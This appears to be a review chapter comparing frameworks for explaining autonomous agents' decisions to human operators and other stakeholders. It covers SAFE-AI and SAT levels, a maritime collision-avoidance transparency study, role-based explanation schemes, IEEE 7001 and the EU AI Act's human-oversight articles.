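*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) turns these methods into a general procedure for AI systems, including robots, planning software and image classifiers. Designers use goal-directed task analysis to find out what a person needs to know about the system, choose explanation techniques that provide that information, and then test whether the person has understood it. For teams, Sanneman and Shah recommend interdependence analysis, but they would add "comprehensibility" because observability roughly covers perception and predictability covers projection, which leaves out comprehension, the level between them.

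The framework sorts explanations into three levels:

- **Level 1, perception:** what the system did or is doing, and what it decided. This includes the inputs it worked from.
- **Level 2, comprehension:** why it did so, and what this means for its goals. For an agent, the reasons include goals, constraints, rules, costs and rewards.
- **Level 3, projection:** what it will do next, what it would do in a similar situation, and what would have to change for it to do something else.

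Level 3 supports two kinds of prediction. In forward simulation, the person predicts what the agent would do after a given change. In backward reasoning, the person works out what would produce an outcome they want.

The earlier drone example illustrates both. The near drone costs 6 and the distant one costs 17. The near drone's missing camera adds a penalty of 8, which is too small to stop the agent sending it. An operator considering a penalty of 12 could use forward simulation to see that the near drone would then cost 18, so the agent would send the distant one. An operator who wants the distant drone sent could instead reason backward to find the penalty p that is needed. The agent chooses the distant drone when 6 + p > 17, so p must be greater than 11, and the operator doesn't have to try penalties one at a time. If the camera is a constraint, no change to the costs will make the agent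 send the near drone. To send it, the operator has to correct the equipment record or remove the constraint.

A level 2 explanation would state the costs and the penalty but not the threshold. An operator could work out the threshold here with one subtraction, but a real planner may weigh hundreds of quantities. Sanneman and Shah note that skilled users can sometimes infer level 3 from level 2 but often can't do the calculations by hand or in time. They add that level 2 explains a particular decision, and understanding one decision doesn't guarantee that a person can predict the next.

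SAFE-AI places several items differently from SAT:

| What the display shows | SAT level | SAFE-AI level |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current goal | 1 | 2 |
| A plan that planning software has produced | 1 | 1 |
| A plan that the agent is carrying out | 1 | 3 |
| The constraints on the plan | 2 | 2 |
| The predicted outcome | 3 | 3 |
| What the agent would do if something changed | Not listed separately | 3 |

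Sanneman and Shah move goals to level 2 because a goal helps explain an action. Their treatment of plans looks odder, because the planned route on the map changes level when the drone takes off. Before take-off, the route is the planner's output, which the operator has to perceive and judge. During the flight, it is a forecast of where the drone will go next.

Most of these shifts make little difference to a designer who has done a task analysis. If the operator needs the goal and the route, both belong on the display whatever their level. Counterfactuals are the exception because they add a way to explore other plans. A SAT display could show one plan's costs, constraints and predicted outcome without offering this.

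Using a second numbering in experiments adds to the existing confusion over what each level contains and can affect scores as well as displays. A question about the agent's goal might count towards perception in a study based on SAT but towards comprehension in one based on SAFE-AI, so two researchers could report different effects from identical answers.

For testing, Sanneman and Shah recommend a version of SAGAT with questions drawn from the task analysis and limited to the agent's behaviour. This ties the test closely to the operator's job, but the test will miss any need that the designer overlooked in the analysis. If nobody realized that the operator needed the age of the equipment records, both the display and the test would omit it. Counting the bad proposals that operators accept is one way to catch such gaps.

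Designers must also decide how much to show at a time. Sanneman and Shah separate the size of a single explanation from the number an operator receives over time, since an operator who can cope with each message may still be overwhelmed by many. Some researchers they cite favour the smallest explanation that will do, but Kulesza and colleagues found in 2013 that completeness mattered more than brevity for accuracy and trust. Sanneman and Shah call for more studies in particular settings, and they illustrate their framework with an imagined planetary rover rather than an experiment.

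### Supervising a ship that avoids collisions

Koen van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, brings together a research programme on autonomous ships that went from task analysis to a controlled experiment. The agent is a collision-avoidance system that detects other vessels, decides which are dangerous and changes the ship's course or speed. The operator supervises it, possibly from a control centre on shore.

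The programme began with the review of 17 experiments on transparency. In the nine that measured situation awareness, van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency either improved it or had no effect. The review did not establish what a ship's supervisor should see, so the researchers next carried out a goal-directed task analysis with 11 navigators. According to van de Merwe's 2023 slides, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, the analysis drew on observation and interviews on ships' bridges, written procedures, and the international rules on which vessel must give way. The researchers studied how navigators avoid collisions themselves and how the job would change if they were supervising instead, and checked the results in workshops with experts.

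The task analysis identified the information but not how much of it to show, or when. In 2023, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, addressed this by sorting the information according to the system's own stages of processing. The system acquires data, analyzes it, selects a decision and carries it out. They reasoned that supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, and only then why it chose a particular manoeuvre. The display therefore starts with the decision and works backwards:

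1. **Decision:** the planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, with current and next actions. In the example, the ship will turn 12 degrees to starboard and give way.
2. **Analysis:** the vessel on a collision course in red and another relevant vessel in orange, with labels for the type of conflict. A marker around the ship shows where it can manoeuvre, and a table lists what the system considered in setting a safe speed.
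3. **Input data:** every vessel the system has detected, its first classification of each, and the condition of its sensors.

SAFE-AI would put the system's decision and its input data together at level 1, but this display puts them at opposite ends. That seems right for a supervisor in a hurry, who needs the planned turn before the sensor readings. The first layer also shows 18 minutes of the ship's future movements, so it supports projection before the display gives any reasons. Revealing the levels in numerical order would have made the first screen much less useful. SAFE-AI doesn't require that order, but designers could infer it from the numbering.

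Five navigators helped develop the displays and test situations. One built 70 traffic situations in a simulator, varying the type of encounter, the amount of traffic and the room to manoeuvre. Two others checked whether the situations were realistic and whether they agreed about who should give way. The other two thought aloud as they reviewed the transparent displays in five situations. Van de Merwe and colleagues asked this pair to describe how they thought the system would resolve each conflict, not how they would resolve it themselves. This matters because an experienced navigator can often guess a sensible manoeuvre from the traffic alone, which would make a poor display look clear.

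In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the system's displays in 16 traffic situations, with two levels of traffic complexity and four levels of transparency. The transparency levels differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The researchers measured situation awareness, workload and the time navigators took to understand what the system had decided and planned.

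Greater transparency improved situation awareness without increasing workload, but showing the system's reasoning made navigators slower to understand its decisions and planned actions. The thesis includes this delay in the effect on task performance that it lists among its findings. The delay supports Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a hurried operator may do better with the action and the forecast alone. It may not matter in open water, where the system shows its plan many minutes ahead, but it could matter in a crowded harbour approach. Van de Merwe and colleagues caution developers about using the same design when time is critical.

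Complex traffic reduced situation awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension. Transparency didn't remove these effects in general, but it did for level 2 awareness, so navigators with the more transparent displays understood the system's reasoning even in complex traffic. This is probably the best argument for showing the reasons, since supervisors are most likely to doubt the system in complex situations.

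The experiment tested understanding, but a navigator who understands a bad manoeuvre may still fail to stop it. The team also kept the traffic situations simple in some respects, with only one conflicting vessel at a time and no bad weather or equipment failure. The third layer should be most valuable in cases such as a faulty sensor, because a supervisor could trace a strange manoeuvre back to bad data, though supervisors may not look that far.

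In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter, van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) found that transparency layers did not improve all three levels of situation awareness equally. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen, but they also tended towards passive decision-making. A clear forecast may make it easier for operators to go along with the system. Designers could test whether it helps to ask supervisors to predict the ship's next manoeuvre before the display shows it, at least in training, where the extra seconds do no harm.

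## What do role-based frameworks say each person should be told?

Role-based frameworks list the people around a system and state what information each should get. A task analysis starts from one person's job, but an agent's supervisor is seldom the only person who needs to know what it did. After a drone photographs a suspected bomb, for example, a commander has to decide whether to close the road, and the people who live beside it may want to know why they had to leave. If the drone crashes, an investigator will ask what went wrong. Most role-based frameworks come from research on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, so they fit systems that make recommendations better than agents that go on to act.

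### Operators and executors

Instead of asking whether a system is interpretable, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, ask who can interpret it. They define six roles and illustrate them with six scenarios, one of which is a military operation to kill or capture a target whom software helps to recognize:

| Role | In the military scenario | What they want | What they need |
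|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Staff of the militaries and contractors that built the system | To improve it | Explanations and transparency |
| Operator | Analysts | To ask the system the right question and pass on useful answers | Explanations, plus transparency if good questions depend on it |
| Executor | The mission commander | To make a good decision | Explanations |
| Decision-subject | The target, or whoever the system identifies as the target | To know why, and to challenge or change the decision | Explanations, and sometimes transparency |
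| Data-subject | Other people of interest and their associates | To protect their privacy and know how their data affects others | Transparency |
| Examiner | Members of a later tribunal | To audit or investigate | Explanations and transparency |

Explanations here are reasons for particular outputs. Transparency means information about the system's internal workings and training data, a narrower meaning than human factors researchers give the word.

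The operator's job is narrower too. In this scheme, an operator gives the system its inputs and receives its outputs, while an executor makes the decision, using what the operator passes on. Someone who chooses which drone to send does both jobs, but a person who sends the drone's pictures to a commander is only an operator in the decision about closing the road.

Information can get lost between the operator and the executor. Suppose the software gives an 80 per cent chance that the object is a bomb, and the operator can see that dust was obscuring the camera. If the operator reports only the 80 per cent, the commander won't know that a second pass might settle the question. Tomsett and colleagues expect operators to pass on either everything or a summary, depending on the executor, and to go back to the system when the executor asks for more. An operator may therefore need access to explanations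 that they don't use in their own decisions.

It isn't always clear who the executor is. When a bank clerk tells a customer that the software has refused a loan, Tomsett and colleagues count the senior staff who set the lending rules as the executors, because the clerk only communicates the result. Tomsett and colleagues could not agree whether the executor of a medical decision is the doctor or the patient. With a route-planning app, the driver is operator, executor and decision-subject at once.

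The executor is harder to identify when an agent acts without approval. If a drone chooses its own detour, no person makes that decision at the time. By the logic of the loan example, the executor is whoever set the drone's rules, and that person needs to know the rules' likely effects before take-off. But Tomsett and colleagues also allow that machines may increasingly fill these roles. The drone itself could then be the executor, and it would be unclear which human should get the executor's explanation.

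The scheme also helps system owners decide what to withhold. A loan applicant who knows exactly how the software scores risk might game it, and a military target might use similar knowledge to avoid detection. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that owners could give each role different access, for example to protect personal data.

Examiners need records that nobody else may ever look at. Any explanation the system generates later should match the one it would have given at the time. That is difficult if the system keeps learning, because a drone whose software has learned from 200 more flights since an accident may give a different reason for the same turn.

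### Where other schemes put the operator

Later that year, the same five researchers grouped people differently, by why they want explanations, in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018). Developers want to test and improve a system, theorists want to understand how such systems work in general, and ethicists want assurance that a system is fair and accountable. Users want help deciding whether and how to act on a system's outputs, or justifying what they did.

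Preece and colleagues group operators, executors and decision-subjects together as users. At an insurer, for example, this puts the employee using the software, the company's director and the customer in one group. The grouping may help explain why the research community has different ideas of what an explanation is, but it gives a designer little help in deciding what the employee's screen should show. Preece and colleagues acknowledge that users, whom they consider the most influential group, are barely represented in the research literature.

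Their more useful proposal is a single explanation in three linked layers, which each person can open as far as they need. In their example, software identifies a gorilla in a photograph. The traceability layer, mainly for developers and theorists, highlights the parts of the image that most affected the result. The justification layer, for developers and users, identifies those parts as gorilla features. The assurance layer, for users and ethicists, shows that the software does not mistake images of humans for gorillas.

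With this arrangement, a commander and an investigator could look at different layers of the same record. The links also make it harder to offer a justification unrelated to how the system reached its result. But Preece and colleagues warn that technical detail can overwhelm people or make them trust a system less. A plausible explanation can also confirm what someone already believes unless it comes with counterexamples.

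Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?*, would instead give each group its own explanation and its own test of whether the explanation worked:

- **Developers and AI researchers** inspect the model or simulate it with a simpler one. Tests check how completely the explanation covers different scenarios.
- **Domain experts**, such as lawyers, question the system in conversation or through interactive graphics that use their profession's terms. Evaluators test their comprehension and performance, and survey their trust.
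- **Lay users**, who receive the final decision, get several counterfactuals, such as "with £3,000 more income, you would have got the loan". They then fill in a satisfaction questionnaire.

Ribera and Lapedriza's framework has no separate category for operators. A drone operator would presumably count as a domain expert, but they imagine an expert with time to explore the explanation, and an operator may have only ten seconds to approve a flight. Their test for lay users is also weak, because a loan applicant could be satisfied with a wrong explanation.

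### The IEEE transparency standard

A standard has to turn such needs into something an assessor can check. IEEE, the professional association for electrical and electronics engineers, publishes one for robots and other autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which is the source of the levels below. The final version, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), appeared online in March 2022.

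The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the stakeholder can understand. The five stakeholder groups are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

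The draft deliberately sets level 1 at what a well-designed robot of the time would already have, and some higher levels beyond what the technology could then do. A robot's level for one group is independent of its level for another.

Winfield and colleagues invent a company called nextVac that wants to sell a robot vacuum to hospitals. The right-hand column gives invented examples of what each user level might offer a cleaner who wants to know why the robot has stopped outside a ward.

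| User level | What the draft requires | What the cleaner might get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A page listing three reasons for stopping: a blocked doorway, a wet floor or a low battery |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualization or simulation | A simulation in which the cleaner puts a trolley in the doorway and the robot stops |
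| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, with a spoken or displayed answer | "The floor sensor detected liquid." |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | Asked what happens if someone mops the floor: "I would check again in two minutes and go in." |
| 5 | Not defined | – |

The user levels are not cumulative, so a robot could have the simulation without the written manual. Level 4 matters most to people who have to plan around a robot. Winfield and colleagues give the example of someone asking a care robot what it would do if they fell or forgot their medicine. The answers let the person predict the robot's behaviour before an emergency.

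For nextVac's robot, they specify only user levels 1 and 2. They reason that the robot doesn't need to answer questions because it has few behaviours, which its lights and sounds will indicate. That may be too optimistic, since a robot with few behaviours may still have several reasons for each. A light can show that the robot has stopped, but the cleaner also needs to know whether to move a trolley, mop the floor or charge the robot.

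The accident investigators' levels do build on each other. Level 1 is a recording of the robot's surroundings. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements. Level 3 puts the log into a standard format and adds high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualizing the log. The specification for nextVac stops at level 3, so if a patient tripped over the robot in a corridor, an investigator could find that it had decided to stop there but would have to infer why from the sensor readings.

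The specification covers the other three groups as follows:

- **Public, levels 1 and 2:** the robot is recognizably a machine, its lights and sounds indicate what it is doing, and people can see where its sensors are. The company publishes what data the robot stores and why.
- **Safety certifiers, level 3:** they get descriptions of the system and how the company validated it, together with a simulation. Higher levels may require source code and everything needed to repeat the tests.
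- **Lawyers and expert witnesses, level 4:** the company has certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, processes for ethical governance and a complete audit trail of all three.

The draft classes operators as users, whom it treats as non-experts. That description fits a hospital cleaner better than a trained drone pilot. None of the four defined user levels requires a live display of what the robot is doing or plans to do next. In the nextVac example, live indications appear under the levels for the public. A drone maker could therefore reach user level 4 without showing the drone's route on the operator's map.

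The threshold for compliance is very low. A robot needs only level 1 for one group, which a user manual would satisfy. Winfield and colleagues say it would be misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for each group, and that an ethical risk assessment should guide which levels a system needs.

An assessor checks whether each required feature is demonstrably present. This makes the standard practical, but it doesn't measure whether anyone understands the robot better. A "why" button that gives a plausible but false reason would violate the draft's honesty requirement, but an assessor who checked only that the button worked could miss this. The drafters debated whether a raw log might be safer than an explanation, because any interpretation the system generates could introduce errors.

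### Provider, deployer and overseer under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides the duty to inform between organizations. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The Act's term "operator" includes both, so a drone company could be an "operator" while the employee at the controls is not. The Act refers to that employee as the natural person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight.

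The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in hiring or banks use in credit scoring. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to the drone looking for a roadside bomb.

Information passes from the provider to the deployer and then to the overseer. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use its output properly, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions include the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures.

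Article 14 deals with the overseer. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that this person can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
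- intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt.

The provider may build the necessary oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or both. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, and tell people when they are subject to decisions that involve one.

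Suppose a provider knows that its hiring software underrates applicants who took a career break, and says so in the instructions. The deployer's personnel department receives them, but the recruiter who approves the shortlist sees only a ranking, and so can't correct for the weakness. Training could inform the recruiter, as could a note beside the affected applicants. Article 14 leaves that choice open because it states what the overseer must be able to do without prescribing what the screen should show.

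This flexibility also makes compliance hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the recruiter has an override button. An evaluator could test whether the recruiter would use it at the right time by planting faulty rankings and counting how many the recruiter catches. The choice of method matters most for over-reliance, because a person can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

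### What applies now

As of December 2026, Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

| High-risk system | When Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply |
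|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, which includes many robots | Not directly; equivalent safety requirements must apply through the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 |

The change for machinery affects robots most. The Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14, into the EU's machinery regulation. It does not have to include Article 26, so the deployer's duty to choose a competent overseer may not carry over, although workplace safety law may require something similar. A hospital cleaning robot whose software prevents collisions would probably come under these rules.

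Providers can also keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new requirements if they lawfully sold the first unit before the relevant date and do not significantly change the design. An employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2029 that its maker never had to adapt to Article 14, if that model first went on sale in November 2027.

Other parts of the Act already apply. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments did not suspend the bans on certain AI practices or the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. General transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system when this isn't obvious. This disclosure helps members of the public recognize a chatbot, but it doesn't inform the chatbot's supervisor about its plans.

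Article 4, on AI literacy, is the existing duty closest to an operator's needs. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate or use their systems, considering each person's knowledge and the setting where the system is used. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, so providers and deployers no longer have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

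### Is a role a good guide to what someone needs?

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects that roles mix up what people know with what they want to do. A doctor and a patient may both be "consumers" of a diagnostic system, but they need different explanations because their medical knowledge differs. The label "executor" doesn't distinguish them either, because both make decisions, the doctor about what treatment to offer and the patient about whether to accept it. An auditor may also want the same case-by-case detail as a developer without knowing much about machine learning.

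Roles also look too static, because what a person needs to be told can change while their role stays the same. A drone operator might need to know what a thermal image is on their first shift, and might want only the exceptions by their hundredth.

People in different roles often share the same aims. Earlier schemes usually assign fault-finding to developers, but people affected by a system's errors may be better at spotting them. For example, the operator who knew about the drone's new thermal camera could have corrected the planner's records without understanding how the planner worked.

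Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (learned from study), instrumental (learned from using tools) or personal (gained from experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider surroundings. A drone operator might have studied infrared physics, learned to use a thermal camera, and remember how a certain road looks at dusk. Job descriptions rarely mention that sort of memory, but it could let the operator recognize a false alarm.

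They divide needs into two long-term goals (understanding and trust), seven shorter-term objectives and five tasks. The objectives include acting on an output, justifying an action and contesting a decision. For example, an operator deciding whether to act on a bomb warning mainly needs to judge how reliable it is. When justifying the decision to a commander an hour later, the same operator needs to know what information the software used.

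Suresh and colleagues found that their categories could consistently describe the people and needs in 58 papers on interpretability. This shows that the categories are flexible, but the researchers did not test whether using them leads to better displays. The categories also give designers a lot to consider, because three kinds of knowledge, three contexts and seven objectives make 63 combinations, even without counting tasks.

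Defenders of role-based frameworks could argue that people's needs do vary by role in practice. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed practitioners in industry and identified builders, breakers and consumers of models, whose tasks differed according to the stage of the project. But they also found that people negotiated with each other over what counted as interpretable, which fits poorly with a fixed list of what each role should get.

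The case for using roles is stronger for rights and records. A loan applicant's right to challenge a refusal shouldn't depend on how much they know about statistics. An accident investigator needs a log that the designers built in years earlier, when nobody could have known who the investigator would be or what they would understand. Tomsett and colleagues also say that one person can hold several roles, so the doctor and the patient in their scheme can share one role and differ in others.

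The objection is probably weaker for operators than for patients or loan applicants, who may have almost nothing in common besides their role. Employers select and train operators, so any qualified drone operator, for example, should be able to read a thermal image. Designers can rely on that training when deciding what to leave off the screen, as long as employers actually provide it.

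## How do situation-awareness and role-based frameworks compare?

Role-based schemes identify who needs information about a system. SAFE-AI is a method for working out what one of those people needs, and SAT lists what an agent could show that person.

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* describes an imaginary rover that searches another planet for water. Water is more likely near certain types of rock, so the rover's reward for examining a rock depends on its type. Time spent driving and doing science tasks counts as a cost. The rover also has to stay within its power limits and avoid ground it can't cross. Software trained to classify rocks processes its camera images. An engineer monitors the rover's health, a scientist monitors its scientific work, and either can ask it to do something new.

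### What the engineer and the scientist would see

A SAFE-AI analysis gives the two people different displays:

| SAFE-AI level | Engineer | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what | Terrain; battery level; planned path and next stop; next science task | Next science task; photograph of the rock; the rock's classification |
| 2: why | Map of path costs; battery use for the path; possible science tasks and their rewards; battery use for each task | Possible science tasks and their rewards; features behind the classification, such as colour; its sensitivity to light |
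| 3: what next, or what if | How far the rover can drive on its current charge; battery left after each possible task | How the software would classify the rock in different light |

Only the next task and the list of tasks with their rewards appear in both columns. Sanneman and Shah leave out the rest because unnecessary information could overload people and harm their performance.

By their account, SAT would cover the rover's decision, its plan, its costs and rewards, its constraints and what it will do next. SAFE-AI would add the rock classifier's inputs and outputs, the features it relied on, its sensitivity to light, and the effect of changing an input. This comparison seems to slightly understate what SAT covers. The 2014 report on SAT includes a colour-coded list of how reliable each input to a plan is, and a designer could use it to flag a rock that the rover photographed in shadow.

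More importantly, SAT has no step for deciding which information a particular person can do without. A designer who used SAT alone might give the engineer and the scientist the same full display. Sanneman and Shah suggest that designers treat such a display as a starting point, then select what each person needs and add what is missing.

Selecting information by role has its own risks. The scientist can request a drilling task but sees no battery information, so might request one the rover doesn't have the power for. The engineer sees a high reward for a distant rock but not that the classification depends on the light, so could approve a long drive to a worthless rock if the software has misread a shadow. Either the two supervisors have to talk to each other, or each display needs a short warning based on the other's information, such as "not enough power for this task".

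### Three questions about a battery

For a SAGAT test, which freezes the simulation to question the operator, Sanneman and Shah suggest three questions for the engineer while the rover is driving between two science sites. The answers here are invented, for a rover that needs 30 per cent of its battery for the science task and must keep 10 per cent in reserve:

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
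| 1 | What is the battery level? | 60 per cent |
| 2 | How much power does the rover need to reach the next site? | 25 per cent |
| 3 | Does it have enough to get there and do the science task? | No: 60 − 25 − 30 = 5 per cent, which is below the reserve |

An engineer who forgot the science task would expect 35 per cent of the power to remain and answer yes to the last question. But an engineer who guessed would have an even chance of being right, so it would be better to ask how much power will be left.

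The questions also leave out the rover's reasons. SAFE-AI defines its second level as explaining why a system acted as it did, but the answer to the second question is a quantity. An engineer could answer all three correctly without knowing why the rover had passed a nearer rock. A full test would also need a question about that choice.

### Where a role-based scheme would put them

Tomsett and colleagues' definitions fit the rover case fairly well, though they don't discuss a rover themselves. The engineer and the scientist both give the rover inputs and receive its outputs, so both are operators. Both also make decisions, so they are executors too. The scheme therefore classifies them the same way and doesn't distinguish the engineer's need to know about the battery from the scientist's need to know about the rocks.

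Tomsett and colleagues suggest techniques for operators, such as highlighting the parts of an input that most affected the result. This would help the scientist see that the software had relied on a rock's colour, but it would do little to tell an engineer whether the rover can get back out of a crater.

The scheme is more useful for finding people whom the rover example leaves out. Every system in Tomsett and colleagues' model has creators, and here they include whoever trained the rock classifier, who would want to know which rocks it misclassifies. If the rover is lost, a board of inquiry becomes the examiner and needs records of what the rover detected and decided. There are probably no data-subjects, since the classifier learned from pictures of rocks, not personal data.

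### Six differences

| | SAT | SAFE-AI | Role-based schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What an agent could show | What a person has to decide | Who uses, is affected by or investigates the system |
| Unit of analysis | An agent | One person's goals and decisions | A group with the same relation to the system |
| Time pressure | The operator may skip the reasons | Designers limit the size and number of explanations | Little guidance |
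| People outside the control room | Not covered | Possible, with a separate analysis for each | Covered |
| Testing | Questions about each level | Questions drawn from the task analysis | Ranges from feature checklists to comprehension tests |
| Effort | Low, since the list already exists | High, since designers must study each job | Low, since designers only match people to roles |

SAFE-AI addresses time pressure more fully than SAT does, but it leaves designers with hard choices. Sanneman and Shah cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 rule that people can hold seven chunks of information in short-term memory, give or take two. The scientist's column above has seven entries and the engineer's has ten. Ten may be manageable during a quiet drive, because the engineer can look at the screen again instead of memorizing it. For an emergency, designers have to decide beforehand which three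 or four entries come first, and the task analysis doesn't rank them.

For a hurried engineer, SAFE-AI's third level means showing the 5 per cent that would remain, not just the figures behind it. SAT's advice for hurried operators would lead to much the same display.

The main practical obstacle to SAFE-AI is probably the effort it requires. The ship-docking study needed a long list of requirements for a single manoeuvre at one wharf. A team with two weeks to build a display will be tempted to start from the SAT levels or a list of roles instead. Whether that is good enough should depend on how serious a mistake would be. It is easier to justify for a hospital cleaning robot, which someone can rescue if it gets stuck, than for a rover on another planet, which nobody can reach.

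Even with more effort, designers couldn't extend a task analysis to everyone outside the control room, because they can't interview the members of a future accident inquiry. A role-based scheme at least reminds them to keep a broad record.

### Is SAFE-AI really "role-agnostic"?

Sanneman and Shah call their framework "role-agnostic" and consider role-based frameworks less general. But they write that the information people need depends on their individual roles in the team, and later describe SAFE-AI as focused on human needs and roles.

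The word "role" has two meanings here. Tomsett and colleagues use it for a person's relation to the system, such as operating or investigating it. In SAFE-AI's task analysis, it means a person's job in the mission. SAFE-AI is role-agnostic in that it has no fixed list of roles and uses the same three levels for everyone, but the information designers put into those levels depends heavily on who does what.

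Suppose one person takes over supervising both the rover's health and its science. Under SAFE-AI, this person needs everything in both columns, 15 different items in all. In Tomsett and colleagues' scheme, the person is still an operator and an executor, so nothing changes. SAFE-AI is therefore more sensitive to roles in the everyday sense.

### Successive steps, with some rivalry

For most projects, the approaches work better in sequence than as alternatives. Designers can first use a role-based scheme to list everyone who needs information. They can then do a task analysis for each person who has to act during the mission, and check the results against SAT's list in case the experts they interviewed forgot something. For an inquiry or the public, the role-based scheme may be the only one designers can use. If a SAT-based display already exists, they can start there and adapt it for each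 person.

Suresh and colleagues point out that many methods for explaining machine learning name no intended user, and often make most sense to the people who build them. Listing the engineer and the scientist at the start also makes this problem harder to overlook, although it doesn't show how much each of them already knows.

The two frameworks conflict when a person's role limits what they may see. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the owners of a system's intellectual property from the people who implement it. Suppose a company owns the rock classifier and wants to keep its features secret. The scientist's role gives the company a reason to withhold them, even if the task analysis shows that the scientist needs them to spot errors. Neither framework settles whether the scientist should have access, but the answer is probably yes where a misclassified rock could waste a week of the mission.

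The two frameworks also conflict when a role-based scheme assigns each group a fixed form of explanation. For example, the interactive explanations Ribera and Lapedriza propose for domain experts would suit the scientist better than an engineer whose rover has started to slide.

### Needs that change during a mission

The engineer's needs can change within minutes while the role and the job stay the same. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, studied such changes by interviewing 16 people who had worked with robots repeatedly, in areas including search and rescue, apple picking, mine inspection, surgical training and large-scale sculpture.

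The resulting framework separates required awareness, which is what a person needs to know at a given moment for the team to do well, from actual awareness, which is what the person knows. Required awareness is a band and not a single line, because learning something slightly early or late often does no harm. When actual awareness falls outside the band, one of five gaps opens. CSIRO's *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), a summary by the Australian science agency where most of the team works, matches each gap to its main consequence:

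| Gap | Consequence | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Latency: the person notices late | Delayed action | A drone operator was looking elsewhere and was late to see a low-battery warning |
| Loss: the person never notices | Missed action | An operator watched one robot for too long while another drove itself into difficult terrain |
| Inaccuracy: the person is wrong | Faulty or unnecessary action | Operators forced a slow robot up a rocky slope, and it rolled over and broke the drone on its back |
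| Incompleteness: the person knows only part | Confusion | A robot arm took an odd path because its software had chosen at random from eight solutions |
| Excess: the person tracks more than necessary | Unnecessary effort and fatigue | None reported |

The empty last row matters because the reason for withholding information is to prevent excess awareness. Senaratne and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to recognize excess awareness in themselves. Their participants did agree that nobody needs detailed knowledge of every robot, and eight said that cluttered or duplicated displays made it harder to understand what was going on.

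All 16 participants said that the awareness they needed varied over time. Fifteen linked it to how capable the robot was on its own, and 14 to how critical or difficult the task was. Nine mentioned danger to the robot, its surroundings or people nearby, and eight mentioned the number of robots per person. Five said they needed less awareness as a mission went on, because they had learned what to expect.

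Eight participants also mentioned their role, but they mostly meant whether they were controlling a robot or only monitoring it. They usually needed to know less when the robot had more control. Two participants described an exception, a robot that could change its own level of autonomy. The operator then had to notice each change and judge whether it was right, and could end up fighting the robot for control.

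The agreement of all 16 participants is weaker evidence than it sounds. The interviewers first explained Endsley's model and then asked how required awareness fluctuates, which assumes that it does. Fourteen of the participants were also robotics researchers or engineers, who may understand a robot's algorithms much better than an ordinary operator does. The incidents, such as a robot rolling down a slope, are more convincing than the counts because they don't depend on how the question was worded.

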